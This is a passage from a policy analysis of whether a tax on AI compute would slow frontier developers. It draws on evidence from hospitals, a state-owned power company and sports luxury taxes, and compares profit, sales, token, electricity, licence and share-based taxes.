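The study assumes that companies invest for profit, so it cannot rule out other motives. If a company built data centres for prestige, the method would misread that spending as optimism about productivity. Wachter and Wachter warn that the spending may be a bubble, and that companies racing for a market only one can win may together build more than it needs, because the shares they expect add up to more than the whole market. Cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than their beliefs justify, and the true expectation would then be higher than 2.7.

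The study's model also implies an answer to the tax question, though the study does not state it. The model uses a standard production formula in which equipment earns a third of the value of output. Under that formula, a lasting 25 percent rise in the cost of owning equipment would reduce the amount a company wants by 28 percent (an elasticity of 1.5). This result follows from an assumption about how production works, not from evidence about AI companies. Still, anyone who cites the study as evidence that profit explains the boom should also accept that the companies in its model would respond strongly to a tax.

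Hood's account of how Microsoft would handle a glut also fits the profit motive. She said that most of the company's capital spending goes on chips it can order at fairly short notice, and that if demand weakens, "you just slow down". A company that would slow down because customers were paying less would have the same reason to slow down if a tax took part of what they paid.

### What data would measure the elasticity

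To measure the elasticity, researchers need a price change that reaches some buyers but not others and that does not come from the buyers' own demand. Suppose a tax raises the price of compute by 25 percent for one developer and not for another that is similar in every other way. Over the next year the taxed developer buys 40 percent more chip-hours and the untaxed one 60 percent more. The elasticity is

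−ln(1.40 ÷ 1.60) ÷ ln(1.25) = 0.6.

Both developers bought more, but the comparison removes the growth they had in common, which is what the capital spending totals cannot do.

The memory shortage may have raised prices more for some buyers than for others. Several American cloud companies have multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can raise their prices, according to DRAMeXchange, while other buyers paid the market price. Researchers could compare how many servers each group ordered before and after the price increase. However, the companies that signed such agreements probably expected to need the most memory, and the comparison works only if the limit also applied to the memory in the last server they bought.

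Changes in state taxes could also be used to study how developers respond to higher costs. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a state that ended its exemption would raise the cost of building there by several percent. But developers could build in another state instead, so the local drop in construction would exaggerate the effect of a national tax.

Any such study would need records of chip-hours, because dollar figures combine quantity and price. The records would have to separate frontier training from other uses and include orders as well as deliveries, since deliveries in a shortage depend on the supplier. They would also have to cover several years, because the research spending that Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen studied took a long time to respond fully to its cost.

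The most useful evidence may already be in the companies' internal records. Microsoft told investors that it divides scarce new capacity among cloud customers, its own products, research and the replacement of old servers. A frontier developer has to make similar choices every week. Its records of which computing jobs it delayed, which it cancelled, and what it paid to rent extra chips for the rest would show how many chip-hours it values at only slightly more than their price.

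## How hospitals, state firms and sports clubs respond to prices

The memory shortage raised costs for every AI company at once, so it is weak evidence of how sensitive any of them is to price. Hospitals, power companies and sports clubs have faced price changes that affected some of them much more than others, and many have owners who want something besides profit.

### Nonprofit hospitals and a bonus for poor patients

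In 1990 California began paying some hospitals extra for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Until then, hospitals had recovered about $80 of every $100 they spent on these patients. A hospital qualified for the extra money if poor patients accounted for at least 25 percent of its costs. For a hospital just below that threshold, admitting a few more poor patients could bring in $3 million the following year. Hospitals already above the threshold received at least 40 percent more for each additional Medicaid patient, enough to turn the average loss into a profit.

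In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan used the programme to compare 397 hospitals. He measured how many more Medicaid patients a hospital near or above the line admitted after 1990, compared with hospitals of the same type well below it. Medicaid was enrolling more people in those years, so he adjusted for the neighbourhoods each hospital served.

| Type of hospital | Extra Medicaid patients a year | Share of Medicaid patients, 1990 | Share, 1995 |
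|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 542 | 12% | 15% |
| Private nonprofit | 703 | 45% | 56% |
| Public | −86 | 43% | 29% |

The gap between 542 and 703 could easily be due to chance. Private nonprofits therefore responded about as strongly as for-profit hospitals, while public hospitals did not respond.

A charitable hospital might have wanted to treat more poor people anyway, so uninsured patients are a better test of its motives. They were also mostly poor, but the programme barely changed what a hospital earned by treating them. The nonprofits' share of uninsured patients fell from 48 to 42 percent between 1990 and 1995, while the public hospitals' share rose from 38 to 48 percent. The nonprofits did not spend the new money on better care either. Each $100 they received added about $85 to their net worth, nearly all of it in financial assets. Duggan concluded that their managers were no more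 altruistic than those of for-profit hospitals.

These hospitals are good evidence that nonprofit status alone does not make an organisation ignore prices, which matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. But if the hospitals were not really pursuing a mission, they are weak evidence of how a mission-driven developer would respond. Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles, and Duggan found no comparable sacrifice among the nonprofit hospitals.

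Competition also seems to matter. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the same programme in areas with many for-profit hospitals. He thinks competition is a more likely explanation than tighter finances. Competition with Google and Meta may similarly push OpenAI and Anthropic to watch their costs.

### Why the public hospitals did not respond

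Public hospitals received $1.6 billion of the $1.7 billion that California paid out in the programme's first year, but they kept almost none of it, because the local governments that owned them cut their own subsidies by about $104 for every $100 the hospitals received. A manager who attracted another Medicaid patient took on extra work, while the payment in effect went to the county.

Duggan treats this as a soft budget constraint, because the hospital's finances depended more on its owner's decisions than on its own. Investors who repaid a developer's entire compute tax would have the same effect, since in both cases the price change doesn't affect the budget of the people who decide what to do. However, the counties took back a gain, which a county short of money will gladly do. AI investors would have to cover a loss, which such a county may refuse to do.

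Local governments sometimes let hospitals keep part of the extra federal money. *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (2019) examines a much larger expansion of Medicaid in California. It finds that federal money again replaced a substantial share of local spending on the poor, but this time hospitals' revenue and profits rose considerably, and government hospitals gained the most.

Changes of ownership also affect how hospitals behave. American public hospitals admitted 8.5 percent fewer patients after they went private, and their new owners cut staff, according to SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, which describes later work by Duggan and others.

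### An Italian power company that discounted the carbon price

The European Union requires power companies to surrender a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In Italy, companies sell most of their electricity in hourly auctions, where the plants with the lowest offers run. Suppose that for each megawatt-hour, a coal plant burns €40 of fuel and emits 0.9 tonnes, while a gas plant burns €50 of fuel and emits 0.4 tonnes. With permits at €30 a tonne, the coal plant's full cost is €67 and the gas plant's is €62, so the gas plant should run. But if the coal plant's owner counts only 15 percent of the permit cost, the owner offers electricity at about €44 and the coal plant runs instead.

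Baranek, Boffa and Kastl (2021), in *Revisiting Cap-and-Trade in Presence of Publicly Owned Polluters*, found behaviour of this kind at Enel, Italy's largest generator. The Italian state owns 23.6 percent of Enel and in practice appoints its managers. Between 2006 and 2018, when permit costs rose by €1, the electricity price rose by 93 cents if another company's plant was setting it, but by only 29 cents if Enel's was. After allowing for market power, Baranek and colleagues estimated how much of each cost the companies included in their offers:

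| Cost | Enel | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon permits | 15% | 77% |
| Fuel | 24% | 75% |

Enel discounted the cost of coal and gas, which it had to buy, almost as heavily as the cost of permits. So it can't have discounted permits only because companies received most of them free before 2013 and it thought of them as costing nothing.

Baranek and colleagues think the motive was political, because voters notice electricity prices and a government that controls the largest generator can use it to keep prices steady. They calculate that the standard deviation of the price would have been €36 if every company had made its offers as Enel did, and €46 if all had followed Enel's competitors. Public ownership alone does not seem to have this effect. Italian cities owned half of A2A, but its coal plant at Monfalcone raised its offers at least twice as much as a similar Enel plant when permit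 prices rose. Most of the voters who would have benefited from steadier prices lived elsewhere.

Enel is better evidence for the sceptics' prediction than the public hospitals are, because it gave costs less than full weight even though no one was rescuing it. The state chose Enel's managers but bore only about a quarter of the lost profit. Anthropic's founders are in a similar position, since the share that gives them most of the votes has no claim on profits. VoxEU's *Inefficiency of carbon pricing with government-owned companies* reports that the problem persisted over time, as Enel's investment in renewables and its use of coal also responded less to permit prices than its competitors' did.

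Enel served its owner's political goal by ignoring the permit price. A developer with a mission, however, wants as much compute as it can get, and any tax it pays leaves it less money to spend on compute.

### State firms that follow orders

*State ownership and cost‐effectiveness of environmental policies* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese state-owned companies cut pollution more than private ones when the government ordered reductions. The state firms mainly invested in cleaner equipment, while the private firms mainly produced less. This is still compatible with Enel's behaviour, because the Chinese firms were responding to orders rather than prices. A manager whose career depends on the government has good reason to obey its orders, whatever the price of pollution.

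State firms sometimes respond to prices differently from private firms, rather than less. Meredith Fowlie's 2010 study, summarised by Baranek and colleagues, examined coal plants in 19 eastern US states under a market in nitrogen oxide permits. Government-owned plants were more likely to install expensive pollution controls, possibly because they could borrow more cheaply, while private plants in deregulated markets were more likely to buy permits.

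The Conversation's *State-owned energy companies are among the world's most polluting* describes evidence that state firms respond to carbon prices. State-owned companies in the European carbon market have lower emissions than those elsewhere that face no such scheme. The researchers suggest that governments publicly committed to a carbon market would be embarrassed if their own companies kept polluting. But countries inside and outside the European market differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not show whether private companies responded more.

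Governments can also give orders to companies they own. Climate Econometrics' *For state-owned companies, it's not always just a carbon tax* (2022) describes a study of six state power companies, in countries including China and Mexico, which found that carbon taxes were difficult to apply to them but other tools were often readily available. The American government does not own OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would need new laws to give them similar orders.

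### Baseball's competitive balance tax

Major League Baseball's 30 clubs can pay their players as much as they like, but they owe a tax on any payroll above a set line. The line was $241 million in 2025 and $244 million in 2026. The rate rises with the size of the excess and with the number of years in a row that a club has been over. A first-time payer owes 20 percent on the first $20 million above the line, and a club in its third year or later owes 50 percent. With the rates in Associated Press' *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax after winning 2nd straight World Series* (2025), the Los Angeles Dodgers' bill for 2025 works out as follows:

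| Part of the payroll | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $241 million to $261 million | 50% | $10.0 million |
| $261 million to $281 million | 62% | $12.4 million |
| $281 million to $301 million | 95% | $19.0 million |
| $301 million to $417.3 million | 110% | $127.9 million |
| Total | | $169.3 million |

Another player on $10 million a year would have cost the Dodgers $21 million. They still raised their payroll by $74.4 million in 2025, more than any other club, according to Newsday (2026).

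The 110 percent rate applies to a tier, known in baseball as the Cohen Tax, that the league added in 2022 to curb spending by Steve Cohen, the hedge-fund billionaire who owns the New York Mets. In Cohen's first five seasons as owner, the Mets spent $1.11 billion on players and $320 million on tax without winning a title, and they opened 2026 with a record payroll of $358.4 million. Cohen might have spent even more without the tax.

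Clubs close to the line give clearer evidence. The Chicago Cubs began 2026 just $25,000 below it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Detroit was $2.5 million below. Atlanta paid the tax two years running and then cut its payroll to $234.8 million in 2025. Toronto traded players away in 2024 to get under the line, which reset its rates for the following year. Associated Press puts the saving at $21 million, although the published rates imply nearer $14 million. (Most of the other clubs below the line are no evidence either way. Miami, with a payroll of $86.9 million, would have been far below it without any tax.)

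Nine Major League Baseball clubs owed $402.6 million in luxury tax for 2025, and the Dodgers, Mets, Yankees and Phillies owed 94 percent of it. About half of the money goes to players' benefits and retirement accounts, and the rest to a fund for clubs with lower revenue, so the Dodgers' tax slightly strengthens some of their rivals. The biggest spenders also lose draft position, which they cannot buy back. Five clubs' first picks in the 2026 draft dropped ten places because of their 2025 payrolls, according to Particle.news' *MLB Finalizes 2025 Luxury-Tax Bills as Dodgers Set Record $169.4 Million*.

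### Basketball's limits on the biggest spenders

The National Basketball Association taxes payrolls much more heavily. Since the 2025–26 season, a club has paid $1 for each dollar of the first $5.7 million or so above the tax line. On the next three slices of the same size it pays $1.25, $3.50 and $4.75 per dollar, and the rate keeps rising after that. A club that paid the tax in three of the previous four seasons pays $3.00, $3.25, $5.50 and $6.75 per dollar on the same four slices. A club $20 million over the line therefore owes about $47 million in tax, or about $87 million if it is a repeat payer.

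Some owners were willing to pay bills of this size. The Golden State Warriors owed about $177 million for 2023–24, when they missed the playoffs. The Los Angeles Clippers, owned by former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer, owed about $142 million.

By then, the league and its players had agreed on a different kind of penalty. Their 2023 agreement created a second line, the "second apron", which was about $20 million above the tax line in 2025–26. A club above it cannot combine several players' salaries to trade for a more expensive player, include cash in a trade, or trade its first-round pick in the draft seven years ahead. It also loses its main way of signing other clubs' free agents. These restrictions make it equally hard for rich and poor owners to improve their teams, whereas a $100 million tax hurts a rich owner less.

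Golden State cut its payroll in 2024. Boston, the 2024 champion, traded away two important players in 2025 to get below the second apron. Four clubs began the 2024–25 season above it, but only Cleveland did a year later. The effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from that of the tax, because the rates for the biggest spenders also rose in 2025. The restrictions did not deter Phoenix at first. It stayed above the second apron in 2024–25, paid about $150 million in tax and missed the playoffs before it cut back.

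Baseball's owners now want to go beyond the tax and cap payrolls at $258.2 million, under a proposal they made in November (DiamondCentric's *MLB's New Salary Cap Proposal Could Make Looming Lockout Even More Complicated* (2026)). If the cap used the same measure of payroll as the tax, seven clubs would have begun 2026 above it, and the Dodgers would have had to cut $157 million from their payroll. The proposal suggests that many owners think the tax is too weak, but they would also benefit from paying players less. Players say they will never accept a cap, and when the owners last proposed one, in 1994, the players went on strike for seven and a half months (Associated Press' *Rob Manfred says MLB owners won’t compromise on a salary cap* (2026)). Talks broke down again this year, and the league locked the players out on 2 December (Feinsand's *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences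 lockout* (2026)).

### How far the comparisons extend to AI

Private nonprofit hospitals and county hospitals both had no shareholders, but only the nonprofits responded to the bonus, because they could keep it. This suggests that who gains or loses when costs change matters more than whether an organisation seeks profit. The organisations that responded weakly had an owner that took back the gains, a controlling shareholder that bore little of the cost, or a billionaire who could afford to pay. Frontier developers could be similarly protected if investors repay the tax, founders outvote other shareholders, or a rich parent company covers the bill. OpenAI at the end of 2026 had less protection than most, and would probably behave more like a club near the tax threshold than like the Dodgers.

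Baseball also suggests that a compute tax could affect developers very unevenly. Those with little money would cut back, while one or two of the richest would pay most of the tax and keep going. If the greatest danger comes from the leading developer, the tax could reduce total compute without improving safety much.

The stakes in AI are far larger than in baseball. *If 'baseball is thriving' why is MLB blowing itself up?* (Ackert, 2026) puts baseball's record 2026 revenue at $12.9 billion and the average club's value at $2.9 billion. Anthropic took in more than $12.9 billion in the third quarter alone. A 25 percent tax on its compute commitments would cost it about a hundred times as much in a year as the Dodgers owed. Cohen's $320 million in tax is less than 2 percent of his fortune of more than $20 billion, so he can treat it as the price of a hobby. Very few people could pay Anthropic's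 bill that way. But AI investors have a much stronger reason to keep paying, because success could bring control of a market worth trillions of dollars, which no one expects from a World Series title.

Frontier AI developers also have fewer rivals than Duggan's 397 hospitals, which could compete for patients without any one of them expecting to dominate the state. The developers watch each other closely, and each may refuse to cut back unless the others do. In this respect they are more like sports clubs. A payroll tax spreads talent among clubs and holds down wages, but it is not meant to reduce the total talent in the league. The supply of great players is limited, so when one club gives up a star, another usually signs him. A compute tax would have much the same effect during a chip shortage, but in the longer run it could reduce the total amount of compute.

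A league can also apply its rules to every serious competitor, and a baseball club that dislikes the tax has no other league of the same standard to join. But an AI developer can move some of its training abroad, and an American tax would not apply to its Chinese rivals.

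## Which taxes reach a developer that is not maximising profit

A baseball club that loses money can still owe the competitive balance tax, because the tax is based on payroll rather than profit. An AI developer could avoid many taxes by losing money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products, automation and wealth, and many of these taxes would barely affect the training of a frontier model.

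To compare some of the main designs, suppose two developers each buy 5 billion chip-hours a year for training, at $2 per chip-hour. One has a fixed compute budget of $10 billion and loses money on sales of $8 billion. The other has a parent company rich enough that money doesn't limit its purchases, and its demand for chip-hours has a price elasticity of 0.5. The table shows how many chip-hours each would buy under six taxes.

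| Tax | Fixed budget | Rich parent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 percent of profit | 5.00 billion | 5.00 billion |
| 3 percent of sales | 4.88 billion | 5.00 billion |
| 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity | 4.96 billion | 4.98 billion |
| Licence fee of $1 billion | 4.50 billion | 5.00 billion |
| 25 percent of spending on compute | 4.00 billion | 4.47 billion |
| Half of the company's shares | 5.00 billion | 5.00 billion |

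Only the compute tax makes much difference to both. The levy on shares takes no cash, but it changes who decides how many chips to buy.

### Profit taxes and immediate write-offs

Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The profitable technology companies pay little. Ramzanali cites effective rates for 2025 from 1.4 percent at Amazon to 7.9 percent at Alphabet, Google's parent, against an official rate of 21 percent. One reason is that American companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.

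This rule is especially useful to a founder who would rather have compute than cash. A developer with $10 billion of profit can pay $2.1 billion in tax and keep $7.9 billion, or spend all $10 billion on chips and owe nothing. The profit tax therefore gives the developer a reason to buy more compute.

A profit-seeking company has no reason to buy less either. If a chip costs $100 and earns $110, the deduction saves the company $21 and the tax on the earnings costs it $23.10. The company keeps $7.90 of the $10 gain, so the chip is still worth buying. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that a tax with full write-offs and no deduction for interest falls only on returns above the minimum that investors require. They add that the tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult in practice. Doing so would also work against slowing AI, because if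 the government refunded 21 percent of a loss-making developer's spending, a $10 billion budget would buy 6.33 billion chip-hours instead of 5 billion.

Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to end immediate write-offs for AI data centres, and that Senator Ron Wyden proposed the same in a white paper in August. If owners had to spread the deductions over the usual five-year schedule, and they discount future savings at 7 percent a year, equipment would cost them about 3 percent more. The change would resemble a very small compute tax on companies with taxable profits. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute predicts in Leddy's article that companies will build the data centres even without their current subsidies.

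A tax on unusually large profits might reach a loss-making developer indirectly, through its investors. Faivre and Cen suggest such taxes for the risks of very large models, because the biggest firms gain most from these models, though they concede that the tax would not single out harmful uses. A one-in-ten chance of owning a $5 trillion company is worth $500 billion, but only $250 billion if a tax would eventually take half of the company's value, so investors would have less reason to cover today's losses. The tax would have this effect only if investors believed it would survive until the developer dominated its market, and by then the developer could afford a great deal of lobbying.

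### Taxes on tokens and sales

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax AI companies on the tokens their models handle or on their revenue, whichever comes to more. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress on 6 August, and it is before two House committees. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would start at 2 percent of the tokens' value and 3 percent of revenue, and would rise if unemployment goes above 5 percent. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

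At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3 percent of revenue would be about $2 billion a year, while the 25 percent compute tax on its commitments for the year to September 2027 would be $17.7 billion. A developer that trained an enormous model and sold nothing would pay no sales tax. Faivre and Cen warn that a token tax could also lead developers to move work to computing that produces no taxable tokens.

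A growing part of that untaxed work may be a developer's own use of its models to build better ones, which Mowshowitz considers central to Anthropic's plans. Casar's bill might cover some of it. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, says the tax would apply to the market value of all tokens a company processes, or to its AI sales plus dealings with related companies. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar mentions only tokens that companies sell. Only the broader reading would tax a laboratory for research done by its own AI systems.

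A tax on sales alone could speed up training. If the tax raised prices and drove customers away, a developer with long-term chip contracts would have spare capacity, and the obvious use for it would be research.

Token taxes are better suited to other purposes, such as protecting government revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes them for that purpose, and would have governments charge them at the point of sale so that a company cannot escape by running its models abroad. Auditors would first check token counts from outside and could later inspect the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood also prefer taxing people's final use of AI, and object that a compute tax would discourage investment while humans are still the main consumers. However, they deliberately leave out taxes meant to prevent harm.

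### Taxes on computing, data and electricity

A compute tax applies to a training run from its first day, whether or not anybody buys the model. But Faivre and Cen point out that large firms could avoid a sales tax on data-centre compute by building their own data centres, as Google and Meta already do. They conclude that a tax covering a company's own machines would have to be a fixed charge per unit, such as a dollar amount for each chip-hour.

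Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act comes closest to a compute tax. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, noted in October that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about a thousand times as much computing per kilobyte of text as training one with a billion. If the tax simply counted kilobytes of text, a developer would owe the same for training either model on the same amount of text.

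An early proposal for a data tax, made in a discussion paper from the time of GPT-4, based the charge on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters. The computing needed for training grows roughly in line with that product, so the data tax was nearly a compute tax. At a rate that charged $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data, the tax on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data would have been 73 cents. Anyone who trained an existing model further would have paid the difference between the old charge and the new one, so splitting a run into stages would have saved nothing.

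Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centres use. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the tax into law on 30 June 2026 as part of the state budget, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The tax took effect the next day and ends in June 2028. It is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and also applies to power that data centres generate themselves. For a chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, the tax comes to 1.4 cents an hour, or 0.7 percent of a $2 hourly rental price.

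The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) lets the state keep at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to data centres in proportion to what they paid. Data centres reach that limit at a combined 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond it, the industry as a whole pays nothing more for extra computing, and each operator pays more only to the extent that its share of the total grows.

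Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which is probably worth more than the new tax costs. If a one-gigawatt site needs $20 billion of equipment, exemption from a 5 percent sales tax saves its owner $1 billion. The owner would take more than ten years to pay that much in electricity tax, even with the site running at full power. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill for a similar federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. On its own, that tax would slow frontier training very little.

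### A licence fee and the number of rivals

The $1 billion licence fee in the first table affects only the developer with a fixed budget, in line with Baumol's result. The fee would equal about a tenth of what OpenAI had raised in its latest funding round by early November, but less than half a percent of Anthropic's available funds after its share sales.

A larger fee could change the race by removing a competitor. In Tullock's contest for a $40 billion prize, each of *n* identical developers spends

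$40 billion × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

on compute. With three developers, that is $8.9 billion each, and each expects to come out $4.4 billion ahead. A fee of $5 billion would make all three expect a loss, so one would probably leave. The two that remained would then spend $10 billion each. At $2 an hour, the total falls from 13.3 billion chip-hours to 10 billion, while each remaining developer's purchases rise from 4.4 billion to 5 billion. The fee would help if the danger depends on the industry's total compute, but make matters worse if it depends on the largest training run.

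### The Sanders levy on shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would make AI companies pay in shares. Each company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. The company would lose no cash, so it could buy as many chips right after issuing the shares as it could before.

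However, Anthropic's founders would lose control if the Treasury's shares carried the same votes as the old ones, because their share of the votes would fall from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent. A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of the company's finances. Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A founder who would willingly pay a $10 billion tax to stay in charge might fear this levy much more.

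The bill would also make it harder to raise money by selling shares, because the Treasury would receive one new share for every share a company sold later. Take a company worth $100 billion, half of it in private hands, that sells $10 billion of shares to pay for compute. If the compute adds *W* billion dollars to the company's value, the new investors hold shares worth $10 billion and the Treasury receives another $10 billion of shares. The private shareholders who were there before own half of what remains:

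(100 + *W* − 20) ÷ 2.

This matches or exceeds the $50 billion they started with only if *W* is at least 20. Shareholders who care about money would therefore demand $2 of value for each $1 of compute, as they would under a 100 percent compute tax. A company could avoid the extra levy by borrowing, and founders who care more about the mission than the share price might sell the shares anyway.

Google and Meta would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest. The new AI companies could no longer count on advertising profits and would have to persuade outside investors to fund them. This would harden their budget constraints, which no ordinary tax on the parent company would do.

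The bill is less useful for slowing the race because it bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. In Gan's model, most of the reduction in risk comes from slowing all the developers together, and this clause could stop a commission with seats on every board from doing that. The government would also have a financial reason to keep the companies growing, since Sanders expects the fund to start by paying each American more than $1,000 a year.

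The bill is before the Senate Finance Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*). It is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake in AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed its own public wealth fund, but Sanders also wants the public to have the power to say no.

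### The rate that would halve compute use

A compute tax works only if the rate is high enough. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving a developer's purchases takes a tax rate of

2^(1 ÷ *e*) − 1.

The table applies this to the developer that buys 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 each. It assumes that chip owners do not lower their prices, although they would if the supply of chips were fixed.

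| Price elasticity | Tax rate | Tax per chip-hour | Monthly bill for 50 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | $2 | $200 million |
| 0.5 | 300 percent | $6 | $400 million |
| 0.2 | 3,100 percent | $62 | $3.2 billion |

The last row is hard to believe, because the developer would have to find 16 times its original budget to buy half as much compute. Its funders would probably refuse long before that. If they stopped at $1 billion a month, five times the original budget, the developer could buy only 50 million hours at $20 an hour. The tax needed to halve its compute would then still be $18 an hour, or 900 percent.

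The effect of a tax depends as much on how long developers have to respond as on their motives. If their elasticity grew over time from about 0.1 to nearly 1, as Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen's results for research spending suggest, a tax of about 100 percent could eventually halve compute. Halving it immediately would require a rate of more than 100,000 percent under the same formula, so governments should not expect a tax to work in an emergency.

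### How cheaper computing wears a tax away

If computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year, it costs 49 percent of its original price after two years. A tax that doubles the price would then bring it to 98 percent of the original. Developers would still buy less computing than they would without the tax, but after about two years the tax would no longer keep their purchases below the original level.

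Recent prices do not show a single rate of decline. Renting an H100 for an hour cost no less in October 2026 than in March, but newer chips do more work for the money. Tokens cost about 23 percent less to produce on Microsoft's Maia 200 than on the newest of the company's other chips. If costs fell by that much every year, the decline would offset a doubling of the price in 2.6 years.

A fixed charge on each computing operation stays effective for longer than a percentage tax. The next table shows the price of an amount of computing that costs $2 at the start, if the price before tax falls by 30 percent a year.

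| Years | No tax | 100 percent tax | Fixed $2 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 | $1.40 | $2.80 | $3.40 |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.96 | $2.98 |
| 4 | $0.48 | $0.96 | $2.48 |

The fixed tax keeps the price from falling below the original $2, however cheap the hardware becomes. But the tax has to be charged per operation rather than per hour, because newer chips do more operations in an hour.

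More efficient training methods would still weaken a compute tax. The Sanders bill deals with a similar problem. One of its tests for an AI business is whether a model took at least 10^25 operations to train, and the Treasury would adjust that number every year as methods improved. If training became twice as efficient, the threshold would halve. A compute tax could include the same kind of adjustment, so that the charge per operation would double when efficiency doubled.

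### A rate that rises until it works

A government that does not know the price elasticity could write a target into the law and raise the tax until developers meet it. Casar's bill in Congress would already adjust its rates automatically, based on unemployment. For compute, the law might set a target of 80 million chip-hours a month, start with a tax of $0.50 an hour, and raise the tax by half after every quarter in which developers exceeded the target.

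If the developers' elasticity is 0.5, they use 89.4 million hours a month in the first quarter, 85.3 million in the second, when the tax is $0.75, and 80 million in the third, when it is $1.13. If the elasticity is only 0.1, usage doesn't reach the target until the tenth quarter, after nine increases have raised the tax to $19.22. Officials don't need to know the elasticity in advance in either case, but in the second they would have to accept missing the target for more than two years and a final tax nearly ten times the price of the chip.

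Growing demand makes it harder for a tax to limit compute purchases. Suppose developers would buy 50 percent more compute each year at an unchanged price. To hold purchases steady, a government would have to raise the price including tax by 50 percent a year if the price elasticity of demand were 1, and by 125 percent a year if it were 0.5. Purchases would grow again if the increases paused.

A rising rate can also encourage the training it is meant to prevent, because developers who expect a tax of $19 in two years have a strong reason to train as much as they can now. Long contracts and half-finished projects delay their response, so the rate may keep rising after they have decided to cut back, and end up too high. The developer with the $100 billion goal would still ignore every increase up to $18, but the rule would eventually raise the rate past that point, while a legislature that gave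 up at $8 would not.

The size threshold at which the tax begins could change over time, as could the rate. A critic of the early data tax argued that the first model at a new level of capability creates most of the danger, and that charging later developers $1 billion for similar models would add little safety. The critic suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the current leading model's size, such as 30 percent. This would spare most smaller developers, but the leading developer would pay the most, and it may have the richest backers.

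### A lower rate for safer work

A developer that will not scale back might still change its practices if that lowered its tax. Faivre and Cen discuss reducing the tax for firms whose systems score well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. Warner's bill applies a simple version of this idea to the environment. According to the Tax Foundation, data centres with one of the two highest green building ratings would keep their immediate write-offs.

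Suppose the tax is $0.50 a chip-hour, but only $0.10 for a developer that adopts verified safety measures. A developer that buys 5 billion hours whatever the price would save $2 billion a year, so it would gain from adopting any measures that cost less than that. The developer with a fixed budget of $10 billion buys only 4 billion hours at the full rate. With the discount, it could spend up to $1.6 billion on the measures and still buy 4 billion hours. The discount is therefore a stronger incentive for the developer that ignores the price, which an ordinary compute tax fails to influence.

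The discount can also lead a developer to buy more hours. If the safety measures took $1 billion of its fixed budget, the developer would buy 4.29 billion hours at the lower rate, 7 percent more than at the full rate. The measures would then have to reduce the danger of each hour by about 7 percent to keep the total danger the same. A discount from $0.50 to $0.10 makes sense only if the measures remove four-fifths of the harm, since the tax should still cover the rest. Some developers would also receive the discount for precautions they already take. Anthropic might then pay less tax without changing anything, though its competitors would have a new reason to copy it.

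Verification is the weak point. Faivre and Cen warn that firms could learn to pass a test while barely reducing the underlying risk, and that regulators would have to keep updating the tests. It may be safer to reward practices that an auditor can observe, such as letting outside evaluators examine a model before release or monitoring every training run. Nobody knows precisely how much these practices reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so the size of the discount would be as uncertain as that of the tax.

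A tax may nevertheless be easier to pass than a direct safety rule. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Senate can approve major tax laws by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome opponents' delaying tactics. However, senators can object to a reconciliation provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain charge on compute would probably survive such an objection, but a long list of required safety measures might not.
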